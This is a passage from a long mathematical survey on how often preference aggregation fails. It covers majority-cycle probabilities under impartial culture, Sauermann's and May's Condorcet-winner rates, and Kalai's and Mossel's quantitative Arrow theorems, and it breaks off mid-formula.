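# How often preference aggregation fails: probabilistic versions of Arrow's and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems, cycle probabilities and election data

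## The two impossibility theorems and the question of frequency

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning many people's rankings of some alternatives into one collective decision. Elections do this, as do prize juries and search engines that merge several lists of results. Two theorems dominate social choice theory, the study of this problem. Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of building a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, trivial cases aside, every method of choosing a single winner sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Neither theorem involves a probability, so neither shows whether these failures occur in one election in ten or one in a billion. Work on that question goes back at least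 to 1952, when the French mathematician Guilbaud calculated how often majority voting contradicts itself if voters rank three candidates at random.

### Majorities that run in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described the basic difficulty in 1785. Three voters rank the alternatives a, b and c. Voter 1 has the ranking abc (a first, c last), voter 2 has bca and voter 3 has cab. When the alternatives are compared two at a time, each comparison is decided by two votes to one: a beats b (voters 1 and 3), b beats c (voters 1 and 2), and c beats a (voters 2 and 3).

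This is a majority cycle. Each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst, but the majority votes don't produce such a ranking for the group. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same one of the others. The group therefore has no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, writes each ranking as a row of answers to three yes-or-no questions, which makes the mechanism easy to see:

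| | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (abc) | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 (bca) | no | yes | yes |
| Voter 3 (cab) | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight patterns of answers. No voter can answer yes to all three or no to all three, because her ranking would then run in a circle. The other six patterns correspond to the six rankings of three alternatives. The majority, however, decides each question separately, so its answers can form one of the two patterns that no voter could hold.

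### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example concerns one method, majority voting between pairs. Arrow considered every possible ranking rule, meaning any rule that takes a profile (the full list of the voters' rankings, one per voter) and returns a collective preference between every pair of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what has become their standard form. There are five, and each is easy to break:

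- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every profile, however strange. Majority voting breaks this condition if the group simply gives up whenever a cycle appears.
- Social ordering: the collective preferences always fit together into a ranking. Ordinary majority voting breaks this one on Condorcet's profile.
- Unanimity, or weak Pareto: if every voter prefers a to b, so does the group. A rule that returns abc whatever the ballots contain breaks it as soon as everybody prefers b to a.
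- Non-dictatorship: no voter is a dictator, someone whose ranking always decides the outcome. Copying voter 1's ballot breaks it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective preference between two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two.

The Borda count violates the last condition. It gives an alternative one point for every other alternative ranked below it on a ballot, and adds up the points over all ballots. On Condorcet's profile, a, b and c tie with 3 points each. Suppose one voter then moves b above a, so that the ballots are bac, cab and bca. Each voter still ranks a and c as before, but c now has 3 points and a has 2, so the group prefers c to a.

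By Arrow's theorem, no ranking rule for three or more alternatives meets all five conditions. *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel 2009) gives a short proof, the core of which is the construction of a cycle. Under IIA, a rule for three alternatives amounts to three separate functions, one for each column of the table above. Suppose voter 1 can tip the a-versus-b column for some set of answers by the others, and voter 2 can tip the b-versus-c column for some set of answers by the others. With those answers fixed, let voter 1's answer on c versus a be the opposite of her answer on b versus c, and let everyone else's be the opposite of their answer on a versus b. Every row then contains a yes and a no, so every voter has a possible ranking. The third column's result is now settled, but voter 1 can still swing the first column to match it, and voter 2 the second. All three columns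 then agree, so the group has a cycle.

A rule that decides each pair separately and respects unanimity can avoid cycles only if the same voter is the only one who can change the result for any pair, which makes her a dictator. Without unanimity, a few other rules also avoid cycles, such as one that always puts b last and lets a majority decide between a and c, but few people would want to use them.

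### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A choice rule selects a single winner from a profile and leaves the other alternatives unranked, so it cannot produce a cycle. It can fail instead through manipulation, in which a voter gets an outcome she prefers, according to her true ranking, by reporting a different ranking while all other ballots stay the same.

Plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first places wins, is a simple case. A voter can gain by abandoning a hopeless candidate for the lesser evil. For example, five voters have the rankings abc, abc, bac, bac and cba, and ties are broken alphabetically. If everyone votes sincerely, a and b get two first places each and c gets one, so a wins the tie-break. The fifth voter prefers b to a, so she does better by reporting bca, which gives b three first places and the win.

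The Borda count can also be manipulated, as Mossel shows with a two-voter example. If the voters' rankings are abcd and cadb, a beats c by 5 points to 4. If the second voter instead reports cdba, moving a to last place, a drops to 3 points and c wins with 4, without any tie-break.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for systems in which chance plays no role. If a choice rule allows at least three alternatives to win and has no dictator, meaning that the winner does not depend on one voter's ballot alone, then it is manipulable at some profile. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, list exactly which rules cannot be manipulated. These rules form two families. Rules in the first always elect one particular voter's favourite from a fixed set of alternatives. Rules in the second have only two possible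 winners, and moving an alternative up a ballot never hurts it.

### One bad profile

Both theorems are existence results. Arrow's proof constructs a single profile with a cycle, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite prove that at least one manipulable profile exists. To calculate how often such profiles occur, one needs to know how probable each profile is.

The usual starting point is impartial culture, a model in which each voter independently draws a ranking of the alternatives, with every ranking equally likely. With k alternatives there are k! rankings (6 for three alternatives, 24 for four), so n voters can produce (k!)ⁿ profiles, all equally likely. The probability of failure is then the share of profiles on which the rule fails.

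For three alternatives and n voters, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that the probability of failure is at least one in 6ⁿ. With three voters that is one in 216, with ten it is about one in 60 million, and with a hundred it is one in a 78-digit number. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, concedes that if cycles really were that rare, one could argue that the theorem does not hold in practice. The same doubt applies to manipulation and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

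Nor does the theorem rule out odds of this kind for a rule that meets the other conditions. Suppose the group follows voter 1 on every pair unless all the other voters disagree with her about it. With three voters, this is ordinary majority voting. The rule satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator, so some combination of rankings must produce a cycle. But if voter 1 ranks a above b and b above c, a cycle requires every other voter to put c above a. Under impartial culture the chance of that is one in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is already below one in a million with 21 voters. For a large group, however, the rule is very nearly a dictatorship. Since 2002, mathematicians have used quantitative versions of the two theorems to try to determine whether fairer rules can have similar odds.

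How often preference aggregation fails depends on the probability model. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, point out that no result of this type can hold for every distribution of preferences, since for any rule one can choose a distribution confined to the profiles where nobody can manipulate. A distribution can also guarantee failure, as when society always consists of three equal blocs with the rankings abc, bca and cab, which produce a majority cycle.

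Impartial culture lies between these extremes and favours no alternative, which accounts for much of its appeal to theorists. But it describes real voters poorly, because they neither rank candidates at random nor decide independently of one another. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, call the independence assumption "somewhat problematic" because friends, media and polls all influence how people vote. They add that a cycle would be impossible if everyone voted identically.

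### Four events that share a name

Writers on the subject use "failure" for at least four different events:

- The collective ranking is cyclic.
- There is no Condorcet winner.
- There is a Condorcet winner, but a cycle among the alternatives below it.
- Some voter can gain by misreporting.

If all three voters in Condorcet's example rank a fourth alternative, d, first, their rankings become dabc, dbca and dcab. Then d beats every other alternative unanimously, while a, b and c still form a cycle below it. The cycle matters if the group needs a complete ranking, but not if it only has to fill one post.

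For majority voting with an odd number of voters, a cyclic collective ranking means either that there is no Condorcet winner or that a cycle lies below the winner. With three alternatives, a cycle cannot lie below a winner, so "cycle" and "no Condorcet winner" describe the same profiles, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. With four or more, a cycle can occur even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose that every voter puts d first and ranks a, b and c at random. Then d is the Condorcet winner in every election, but in a large electorate the collective ranking is still cyclic about 8.8 percent of the time, the limit that Mossel derives for three alternatives under impartial culture.

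A single voter can sometimes manipulate an election that has no majority cycle, and a cycle does not guarantee that one can. In the five-voter plurality example, b beats a by three votes to two and c by four to one, so there is a Condorcet winner and no cycle, but the fifth voter can still gain by voting insincerely. If instead 40 voters rank the candidates abc, 35 bca and 25 cab, majorities of 65 for a over b, 75 for b over c and 60 for c over a form a cycle. Plurality elects a with a lead of five first places, so no voter acting alone can change the result.

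Which failure is more common can depend on the size of the electorate. Three voters ranking three alternatives can produce 216 profiles. Twelve of these (5.6 percent) contain a majority cycle, and 36 (16.7 percent) are open to manipulation under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking. In all 36, the voters have three different favourites, so a wins on the tie-break, and a supporter of b or c who likes a least does better by voting for their second choice. As the electorate grows, the share of profiles with a cycle rises towards 8.8 percent, while the manipulable share falls and is almost zero for a million voters. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality a single voter can manipulate at most a fraction of profiles proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, because one ballot matters only when the leaders are almost level.

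### Common or rare

On one view, failure is common. The probability of a cycle among random rankings does not fall to zero as voters are added, and the quantitative theorems extend the problem from majority voting to every rule that is not close to one of the exceptions. Mossel summarises these results as showing that ranking is "typically" paradoxical and manipulation easy on average. "Typically" overstates the results, because the theorems give lower bounds that do not shrink exponentially with the number of voters, and a probability can satisfy such a bound and still be small.

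On the other view, failure is rare because real voters don't rank candidates at random. When people agree on what an election is about, or listen to one another, their rankings have far more structure than they would under impartial culture, and studies of large elections seldom find majority cycles. Koehler and Mossel themselves analyse a model in which voters tend towards agreement. When that tendency is strong enough, the probability of a majority cycle is exponentially small in the number of voters.

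Much of the disagreement is about how far real preference profiles depart from uniform randomness, and whether they depart far enough to eliminate cycles or only make them less common. Even when a profile lets some voter gain by manipulation, that voter must notice the opportunity, know enough about the other ballots and act on it. The numbers of voters and alternatives matter too. Most of the evidence that these failures are rare comes from large electorates choosing among a few candidates, whereas developers of AI systems now collect preferences from a handful of raters who compare many responses from the same model.

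## The view that failure is common: cycles among random rankings

The argument that failure is common starts with majority voting under impartial culture. Adding voters does not eliminate cycles, and adding alternatives makes them far more common. With ten alternatives, nearly half of large random electorates have no Condorcet winner.

### Three voters and three alternatives

In the smallest case, three voters each rank three alternatives and answer three questions: do you prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a? No voter can give the same answer to all three, so each says yes at most twice, and together they say yes at most six times. A majority for yes on every question needs at least two yeses on each, or six in total. The majority therefore says yes to all three only if every voter says yes exactly twice and the three noes fall on different questions.

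Three voters can divide the three noes, one each, in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. A voter's single no determines her ranking (a no to "c over a", for instance, means abc), so this gives 6 profiles. Swapping every yes and no gives 6 more, in which the cycle runs in the opposite direction. In total, 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, or 5.6 percent.

### Many voters

The probability of a cycle grows with the number of voters, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Harrison-Trainor's *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) collects figures from the literature: 6.9 percent with five voters, 7.5 percent with seven, 8.0 percent with eleven and 8.2 percent with fifteen. Guilbaud found the limit in 1952. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, reports that he gave the probability of a Condorcet winner as 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) but did not explain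 his method. In 1968 Niemi and Weisberg, and independently Garman and Kamien, linked the limit to the normal distribution, or bell curve. The derivation below follows their approach.

Each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, and the margin for a question is the sum over all voters. If 60 of 101 voters prefer a to b, the margin for "a over b" is 60 − 41 = 19. A cycle occurs when the three margins are all positive or all negative.

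A voter is equally likely to answer +1 (yes) or −1 (no) to any one question, but her answers to different questions depend on each other. Of the six rankings, only abc gives a yes to both "a over b" and "b over c", and only cba gives a no to both. The answers therefore agree with probability 1/3 and disagree with probability 2/3, so their correlation is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Answers to the other two pairs of questions have the same correlation.

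Because the votes are independent, the central limit theorem implies that in a large electorate the three margins, divided by √n, behave approximately like jointly normal variables with mean zero, variance one and pairwise correlation −1/3. Two jointly normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin ρ, which is about 39.2 percent for ρ = −1/3.

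It remains to get from pairs of margins to all three. If all three margins have the same sign, then all three pairs agree. Otherwise exactly one pair agrees, because two of any three signs must match. Let C be the probability of a cycle. The average number of agreeing pairs is then 3C + (1 − C) = 1 + 2C, and it must also equal three times the probability that one pair agrees:

1 + 2C = 3/2 − (3/π) arcsin(1/3)

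C = 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877

The 1/4 in the formula would be the probability of a cycle if the three majority decisions were independent coin tosses, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles. The arcsine term reduces this probability because each voter's ranking is consistent. A voter's three scores always add up to +1 or −1, whereas three independent scores could also add up to +3 or −3. The sum of the three margins therefore has a variance of n, rather than the 3n that independent scores would give. A cycle requires all three margins to have the same sign, which is less likely when their sum varies less.

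Harrison-Trainor generalises this to any number of alternatives and shows that the more cyclic a set of margins is, the less likely it is to arise. But every pattern of pairwise wins, including cyclic ones, has a positive limiting probability as the electorate grows.

The majorities in cycles of this kind are narrow. With a million voters, the sum of the three margins has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the margins in a cycle seldom add up to more than 3,000. A slight shared preference among voters would outweigh margins of that size, which is one reason critics call impartial culture unrealistic.

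With an even number of voters, two alternatives can tie, and then neither is a Condorcet winner, which must beat every other alternative outright. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari show that a given pair ties with a probability of about √(2/(πn)) for n voters, which is 8 percent for a hundred voters and tends to zero as n grows. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, find that the probability of a Condorcet winner differs from its limit by a correction proportional to 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends only on whether n is even or odd. The normal approximation puts the chance that a hundred voters have no Condorcet winner at about one in five, and ties account for more than half of that. The probability approaches its limit much faster when n is odd.

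### More alternatives

With more than three alternatives, it is easier to calculate the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. An alternative a is the Condorcet winner if all k − 1 of its margins against the others are positive. One voter's answers to "a over b" and "a over c" agree when a is the highest or lowest of the three, which has probability 2/3, and disagree when a is between the other two, so the correlation is now +1/3. The probability that a wins is therefore the probability that k − 1 normal variables with pairwise correlation 1/3 are all positive. Multiplying it by k gives the probability that some alternative wins.

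This has a simple formula for three and four alternatives. For five or more, the formulas contain integrals that researchers evaluate numerically. The table converts the limits listed by Harrison-Trainor, which were first calculated by Niemi and Weisberg and by Garman and Kamien.

| Alternatives | Condorcet winner exists | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.23% | 8.77% |
| 4 | 82.45% | 17.55% |
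| 5 | 74.87% | 25.13% |
| 6 | 68.48% | 31.52% |
| 7 | 63.08% | 36.92% |
| 8 | 58.49% | 41.51% |
| 9 | 54.55% | 45.45% |
| 10 | 51.13% | 48.87% |

The pattern is the same in small groups, but the probabilities are lower. With three voters, the chance of having no Condorcet winner rises from 5.6 percent for three alternatives to 27.1 percent for eight.

Going from three alternatives to four exactly doubles the figure, apart from rounding, and it does so for every odd number of voters. The reason lies in how many trios of alternatives form a cycle. With four alternatives, the majority preferences can take four forms:

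- a complete ranking, with no cyclic trio;
- a winner above a cycle of three, with one cyclic trio;
- a cycle of three above a loser, with one cyclic trio;
- a cycle through all four, with two cyclic trios.

Reversing every ballot leaves the probabilities under impartial culture unchanged but turns a winner above a cycle into a cycle above a loser, so those two forms are equally likely. The average number of cyclic trios is therefore twice the probability that there is no Condorcet winner. Four alternatives contain four trios, each cyclic with probability C, so the average is also 4C. The probability that there is no Condorcet winner is therefore 2C.

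The table understates the problem for a group that needs a complete ranking, because it leaves out cycles below a winner. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that, in a large electorate with k alternatives, the probability of a ranking without any cycle falls exponentially in k^(5/3). The probability of a Condorcet winner falls far more slowly and is still 25.5 percent with 27 alternatives.

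### The vanishing winner

In 1968, Garman and Kamien conjectured from calculations for small cases that, for a fixed number of voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of alternatives grows. DeMeyer and Plott made the same conjecture, and Robert May, an Australian physicist, proved it in 1971. May also determined the rate of decline for three voters and found that, for electorates of unlimited size, the probability with k alternatives is approximately √(8π ln k)/k. This formula becomes accurate only slowly as k grows. For 27 alternatives it gives 34 percent, but the true probability is 25.5 percent.

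For a fixed number of voters greater than three, May's work left a gap. His argument gave an upper bound proportional to 1/√k, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, recount in their history of the problem, but nobody knew how close that bound was to the truth. The question stayed open for about fifty years, until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, settled it for every odd number of voters. If n is fixed and k is large, the probability of a Condorcet winner is close to a constant times

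k to the power −(n−1)/(n+1).

The constant depends only on n. For three voters the exponent is −1/2 and the constant is π^(3/2)/2, about 2.78, which agrees with May's result. The formula then gives 28 percent for a hundred alternatives, a slight overestimate, and 2.8 percent for ten thousand. The exponent is −2/3 for five voters and −3/4 for seven, and it approaches −1 as the number of voters grows, consistent with the 1/k in May's formula for unlimited electorates.

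Sauermann's proof contains a simple way to understand the rate. Suppose each voter gives every alternative a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks them from lowest to highest. Every ranking is then equally likely, and an alternative's number is roughly the share of the list ranked above it.

Suppose there are three voters and a has a number of about t from each. Another alternative beats a if at least two voters give it a lower number. Any given pair of voters does so with probability t², and there are three pairs, so the probability that the rival beats a is about 3t². On average, about 3kt² of the k − 1 rivals beat a, so a has a reasonable chance of being unbeaten only if 3kt² is not much more than one. This means t can be at most of the order of 1/√k. The probability that all three voters place a that high is of the order of t³, or k to the power −3/2. Any of the k alternatives could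 be in this position, so the probability that one of them beats all the others is of the order of k times this, or 1/√k.

With a hundred alternatives, then, a Condorcet winner typically has to rank somewhere around the top ten on all three lists. An alternative also wins if it comes first on two lists, whatever the third voter thinks. But this adds little to the chance of a winner, because the probability that two of three voters share a favourite is only about 3/k, or 3 percent for a hundred alternatives.

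The same reasoning works for any odd n. A rival now needs (n+1)/2 voters to beat a, which has probability of order t to the power (n+1)/2, so t can be as large as k to the power −2/(n+1). With five voters and a hundred alternatives, a winner need only be in about the top fifth of each list. However, it must rank that high on five lists instead of three, which outweighs the looser threshold. Multiplying k by t to the power n gives Sauermann's exponent.

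A new alternative adds a possible winner but also gives every other alternative another rival. Under impartial culture, the second effect is larger. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that in the limit of many voters, every additional alternative lowers the probability of a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues extend Sauermann's rate, up to logarithmic factors, to the Luce model, in which some alternatives tend to be ranked first more often than others.

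### Distributions with even fewer winners

Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner can be less likely than it is under impartial culture. Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on Condorcet's paradox, had argued that impartial culture gives the lowest probability one could expect. For example, suppose the alternatives are arranged in a circle, and each voter picks a starting point at random and ranks the alternatives in order around the circle. Only voters who start at a given alternative rank it above the one just before it, so an alternative can be the Condorcet winner only if a majority of voters start there.

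Three voters who rank three alternatives in this way have no Condorcet winner with probability 2/9 (22 percent), compared with 5.6 percent under impartial culture. With ten alternatives, the probability rises to 72 percent. For any fixed number of alternatives, three or more, the probability of a winner shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Sauermann proves that no other distribution gives a lower probability of a winner when voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's formula gives the same minimum.

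Such an electorate is artificial because it comes from a population whose majority preferences are already cyclic, with two thirds preferring a to b, two thirds b to c and two thirds c to a. Sauermann notes earlier work by Tsetlin and colleagues, who proved that impartial culture does minimise the probability of a Condorcet winner for three alternatives when the population has no such cycle. The 8.77 percent probability of a cycle under impartial culture is therefore a ceiling for large electorates drawn from populations without cyclic preferences.

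### Close elections

The ceiling applies to the average over all profiles, and cycles are more likely in some kinds of election. Hązła and colleagues consider elections under impartial culture in which every pairwise vote is nearly tied, meaning that every margin is small compared with √n, where n is the number of voters. They prove that all patterns of pairwise wins become equally likely as n grows through odd values. Three alternatives allow eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so the probability of a cycle approaches one quarter.

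Very close to the point where all margins are zero, the bell curve is almost flat, so each combination of signs has practically the same probability, as if the pairwise votes were separate coin tosses. The negative correlation between the margins, which keeps the overall figure down to 8.77 percent, matters only on the scale of √n, where it makes large margins that form a cycle much rarer than large margins that fit a ranking.

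The effect grows with the number of alternatives. In a nearly tied election with k alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner is k divided by 2 to the power k − 1, which is one half for four alternatives and 5/16 for five. For ten it is about 2 percent, against 51 percent without the near-tie condition. A complete ranking is even less likely, since with five alternatives only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of pairwise majorities contain no cycle.

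The importance of this result depends on how often all the votes are so close. Under impartial culture they rarely are. In an electorate of about a million, all three margins stay within 100 votes in roughly one profile in 1,500. Hązła and colleagues point out that their proof still works if one of the pairwise votes is not close, and they argue that real elections may be close more often than the model suggests. The theorem is about large electorates, however, and need not hold for three voters. Of the 102 profiles in which three voters decide every comparison by two to one, 12 are cyclic, which is 11.8 percent rather than 25 percent.

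### Other symmetric models

Impartial culture is one of several models that favour no alternative, and the probability of a cycle depends on the model. In the best-known variant, impartial anonymous culture, every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives, 2 of the 56 possible tallies are cyclic, so the probability of a cycle is 3.6 percent, compared with 5.6 percent under impartial culture. As the number of voters grows, these probabilities tend to 6.25 and 8.77 percent respectively.

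Under impartial culture, each of the six rankings has very nearly a sixth of a large electorate behind it, and majority margins are very small. Under the anonymous version, the shares vary widely from one election to the next, and a typical margin is a sizeable fraction of the electorate. Cycles are less common under this version, but their margins are usually wide. Another model draws the number of supporters of each ranking separately, with every number up to a fixed maximum equally likely, and gives a cycle probability of 9.17 percent, slightly higher than under impartial culture.

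Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari also study dual culture, in which every ranking is as likely as its exact reverse. A voter is still equally likely to prefer either alternative in any pair, but the rankings need not all be equally common. With three alternatives and many voters, the probability of a cycle depends only on how often each alternative is ranked in the middle. If each is in the middle a third of the time, the probability is the familiar 8.77 percent. If half of the voters put b in the middle and the rest are split equally between a and c, their formula gives 8.3 percent. If 80 percent put b in the middle, with the rest again split equally, it gives 5.7 percent. The probability is zero only when some alternative is never ranked in the middle.

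## The view that failure is common: Arrow's theorem with probabilities

A group that wants to avoid the cycles of majority voting could compare alternatives in other ways, such as weighting its members' votes, delegating to committees or requiring a supermajority to accept a particular alternative. But under impartial culture, no rule that satisfies IIA can make cycles arbitrarily rare unless it is close to a dictatorship or nearly fixes the position of some alternative in advance. Gil Kalai proved a special case of this in 2002, and Mossel proved the general result in 2009. Both proofs use an exact formula for the probability of a cycle.

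### Kalai's formula

With three alternatives, a rule that satisfies IIA consists of three separate decisions. Let f be the group's answer to "a over b?", g its answer to "b over c?" and h its answer to "c over a?", with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The outcome is cyclic when f, g and h are equal.

The expression (1 + fg + gh + hf)/4 equals 1 when the three decisions agree, because every product is then +1. If one decision differs from the other two, two of the products are −1 and the third is +1, so the expression equals 0. Its average over all profiles is therefore the probability of a cycle:

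P(cycle) = (1 + E[fg] + E[gh] + E[hf]) / 4

Here E is the average under impartial culture. Suppose voter 1 alone decides between a and b, voter 2 between b and c, and voter 3 between c and a. The decisions are then independent, so all three averages are 0 and the group has a cycle a quarter of the time. A rule produces cycles less often than this only if its decisions disagree with one another more often than they would by chance.

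Individual voters already do this, since a voter's answers to any two of the questions have a correlation of −1/3. A dictatorship preserves this correlation fully, so the formula gives (1 − 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3)/4 = 0. Any other rule loses some of it, and *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) gives a way to calculate how much.

### Splitting a decision into parts

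Kalai's tool was the Fourier expansion, which splits a decision into contributions from individual voters, pairs of voters, trios and so on. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for three voters' answers to "a over b?", again coded as +1 and −1. Their majority decision is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three say yes, this comes to 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If two say yes and one says no, it comes to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Reversing all the answers reverses the sign.

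Every yes-or-no decision by n voters has exactly one expansion of this kind. It has one term for each set S of voters, which is the product of their answers multiplied by a coefficient f̂(S). The coefficient is the average, over all possible answers, of the decision times that product. For the empty set, this is the average decision, which is 0 if yes and no decisions are equally likely. Because the decision is always +1 or −1, the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so each square can serve as the weight of its set of voters in the decision. In the example, each single voter has a weight of 1/4, and so does the set of all three.

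To find E[fg], multiply the expansion of f by that of g and average each term. The voters are independent, so each average is itself a product with one factor per voter. A voter who appears in only one of the two sets contributes a factor of 0, since her answer is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A voter who appears in both contributes −1/3, the correlation between her two answers. Only the terms with the same set on both sides survive:

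E[fg] = Σ (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S) ĝ(S)

The sum runs over all sets S, and |S| is the number of voters in S. The factor is −1/3 for single voters, +1/9 for pairs and −1/27 for trios, so large sets contribute almost nothing to the disagreement between decisions that prevents cycles.

### The same rule for every pair

Suppose the group uses the same rule for all three questions (f = g = h) and the rule is balanced, meaning that yes and no are equally likely outcomes under impartial culture. The probability of a cycle is then (1 + 3E)/4, where E is the sum of (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)² over all sets S of voters.

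Let W be the total weight on single voters. They contribute −W/3 to E. The remaining weight, 1 − W, can lower E most if all of it is on trios, in which case it contributes −(1 − W)/27. Hence 1 + 3E is at least 1 − W − (1 − W)/9, and

P(cycle) ≥ (2/9)(1 − W).

For a dictatorship W is 1 and the bound is 0. For majority voting, as for every monotone rule (one in which an extra vote never hurts the alternative it supports), a single voter's coefficient equals her influence, the probability that changing her answer changes the group's decision. Her answer matters to a majority only when the others are evenly split, which happens with probability about √(2/(πn)) for n voters. The square of this is 2/(πn), so the n voters together have a weight of about 2/π, or 0.637. The bound is then 8.08 percent, a little under the 8.77 percent that Guilbaud found, because some of the remaining weight is on sets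 of five or more voters, which do even less than trios to prevent cycles.

| Balanced rule | W | Lower bound | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Majority of three voters | 0.750 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Majority of five voters | 0.703 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Majority of a large electorate | 0.637 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Three committees of three voters | 0.563 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
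| Parity of three voters | 0 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Under the committee rule, each committee takes a majority vote, and the group adopts the decision reached by most committees. Under the parity rule, the group says yes if an odd number of the three voters do. Nobody would adopt the parity rule, but it shows that the bound cannot be improved for W = 0.

If a rule treats all voters alike, every voter has the same coefficient, c, so W is nc² and the average of f times the sum of the votes is nc. Because f is always +1 or −1, this average cannot exceed the average size of the winning margin, and with an odd number of voters only majority voting reaches that limit. Majority voting therefore has the largest possible W among such rules. The bound then implies that no balanced rule that treats voters alike, and treats every pair in the same way, can bring the probability of a cycle below 6.6 percent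 with five voters or 8.0 percent with 101. The result contains no unknown constants and applies to small groups as well as large ones.

### From a large W to a dictator

If cycles are rare, W must be close to 1. For example, a balanced rule that produces cycles in 1 percent of profiles must have a W of at least 0.955. The remaining step is to show that one voter has nearly all of this weight.

When W is exactly 1, the group's decision is a weighted sum of the individual answers, and that sum must always be +1 or −1. Changing voter i's answer changes the sum by twice her coefficient, so her coefficient must be 0, +1 or −1. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so exactly one voter has a nonzero coefficient, and the group either always follows her or always does the opposite. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis*, a formalised version of this proof, adds the unanimity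 condition to rule out the second case.

When W is only close to 1, the weighted sum must be close to +1 or −1 for almost all ballots, so its square has a small variance. This variance is twice the difference between W² and the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients. If many voters shared the weight, this sum would be small and the variance large. One voter must therefore have almost all the weight.

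Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor made this argument rigorous. The difficult part was ruling out that a few extreme profiles account for most of the variance. The 2014 survey *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* gives the consequence for Arrow's theorem. If the outcome is free of cycles with probability at least 1 − δ, the decision matches one voter's preference, or its opposite, except on a fraction of inputs proportional to δ.

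Kalai's theorem requires each of the three decisions to be balanced, but they can differ from one another. A similar estimate then gives a cycle probability of at least (5/24)(1 − W), where W is now the average weight on single voters over the three decisions. If the cycle probability is small, each decision nearly follows one voter. That voter must be the same for all three, since otherwise at least two of the decisions would be almost unrelated and cycles would be common. In Mossel's restatement, there is a constant K such that every balanced IIA rule for three alternatives with a cycle probability below ε is within distance Kε of a dictatorship. The distance between two rules is the probability that they give different outcomes.

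The proportional relationship is the best possible, as shown by the rule that follows voter 1 on each pair unless all the others disagree with her. In a large group, this rule's distance from a dictatorship is about 3/2ⁿ⁻¹, and its probability of a cycle is about a third of that.

### Rules that favour an alternative

Kalai's theorem does not cover rules that are more likely to favour one alternative than another, and some of these rarely produce cycles even though no voter is close to being a dictator. Under one such rule, a beats b unless every voter prefers b, a beats c unless every voter prefers c, and a majority decides between b and c. This rule satisfies unanimity, IIA and non-dictatorship.

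A cycle now requires, for instance, that every voter prefers b to a while a majority prefers c to b and a beats c. A voter who prefers b to a ranks c above b with probability 1/3, so even when all voters prefer b to a, a majority for c over b is unlikely. Keller (2010) reports in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that the probability of a cycle under such a rule is at most 0.471ⁿ, which is less than one in seven million for 21 voters.

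The rule does this by putting a first almost every time. The general theorem must therefore allow exceptions other than dictatorships. Mossel identified every IIA rule that never produces a cycle. Such a rule divides the alternatives into blocks and always ranks the blocks in the same order. Each block of three or more alternatives has its own dictator, whose ranking the group either copies or reverses. In a block of two, any method of choosing between the alternatives is allowed.

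With four alternatives, a group could always rank a and b above c and d, choose between a and b by majority, and choose between c and d by tossing a coin in advance for each possible set of ballots. The group's preferences would never form a cycle, but c could never beat a, even if every voter preferred c.

### Mossel's theorem

Mossel's theorem covers any number of alternatives, k, and every IIA rule, balanced or not. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 that depends only on ε, such that the following holds for any number of voters. If the probability of a cycle is below δ, the rule is within k²ε of one of the exceptions just described. One can take

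δ = exp(−C/ε²¹),

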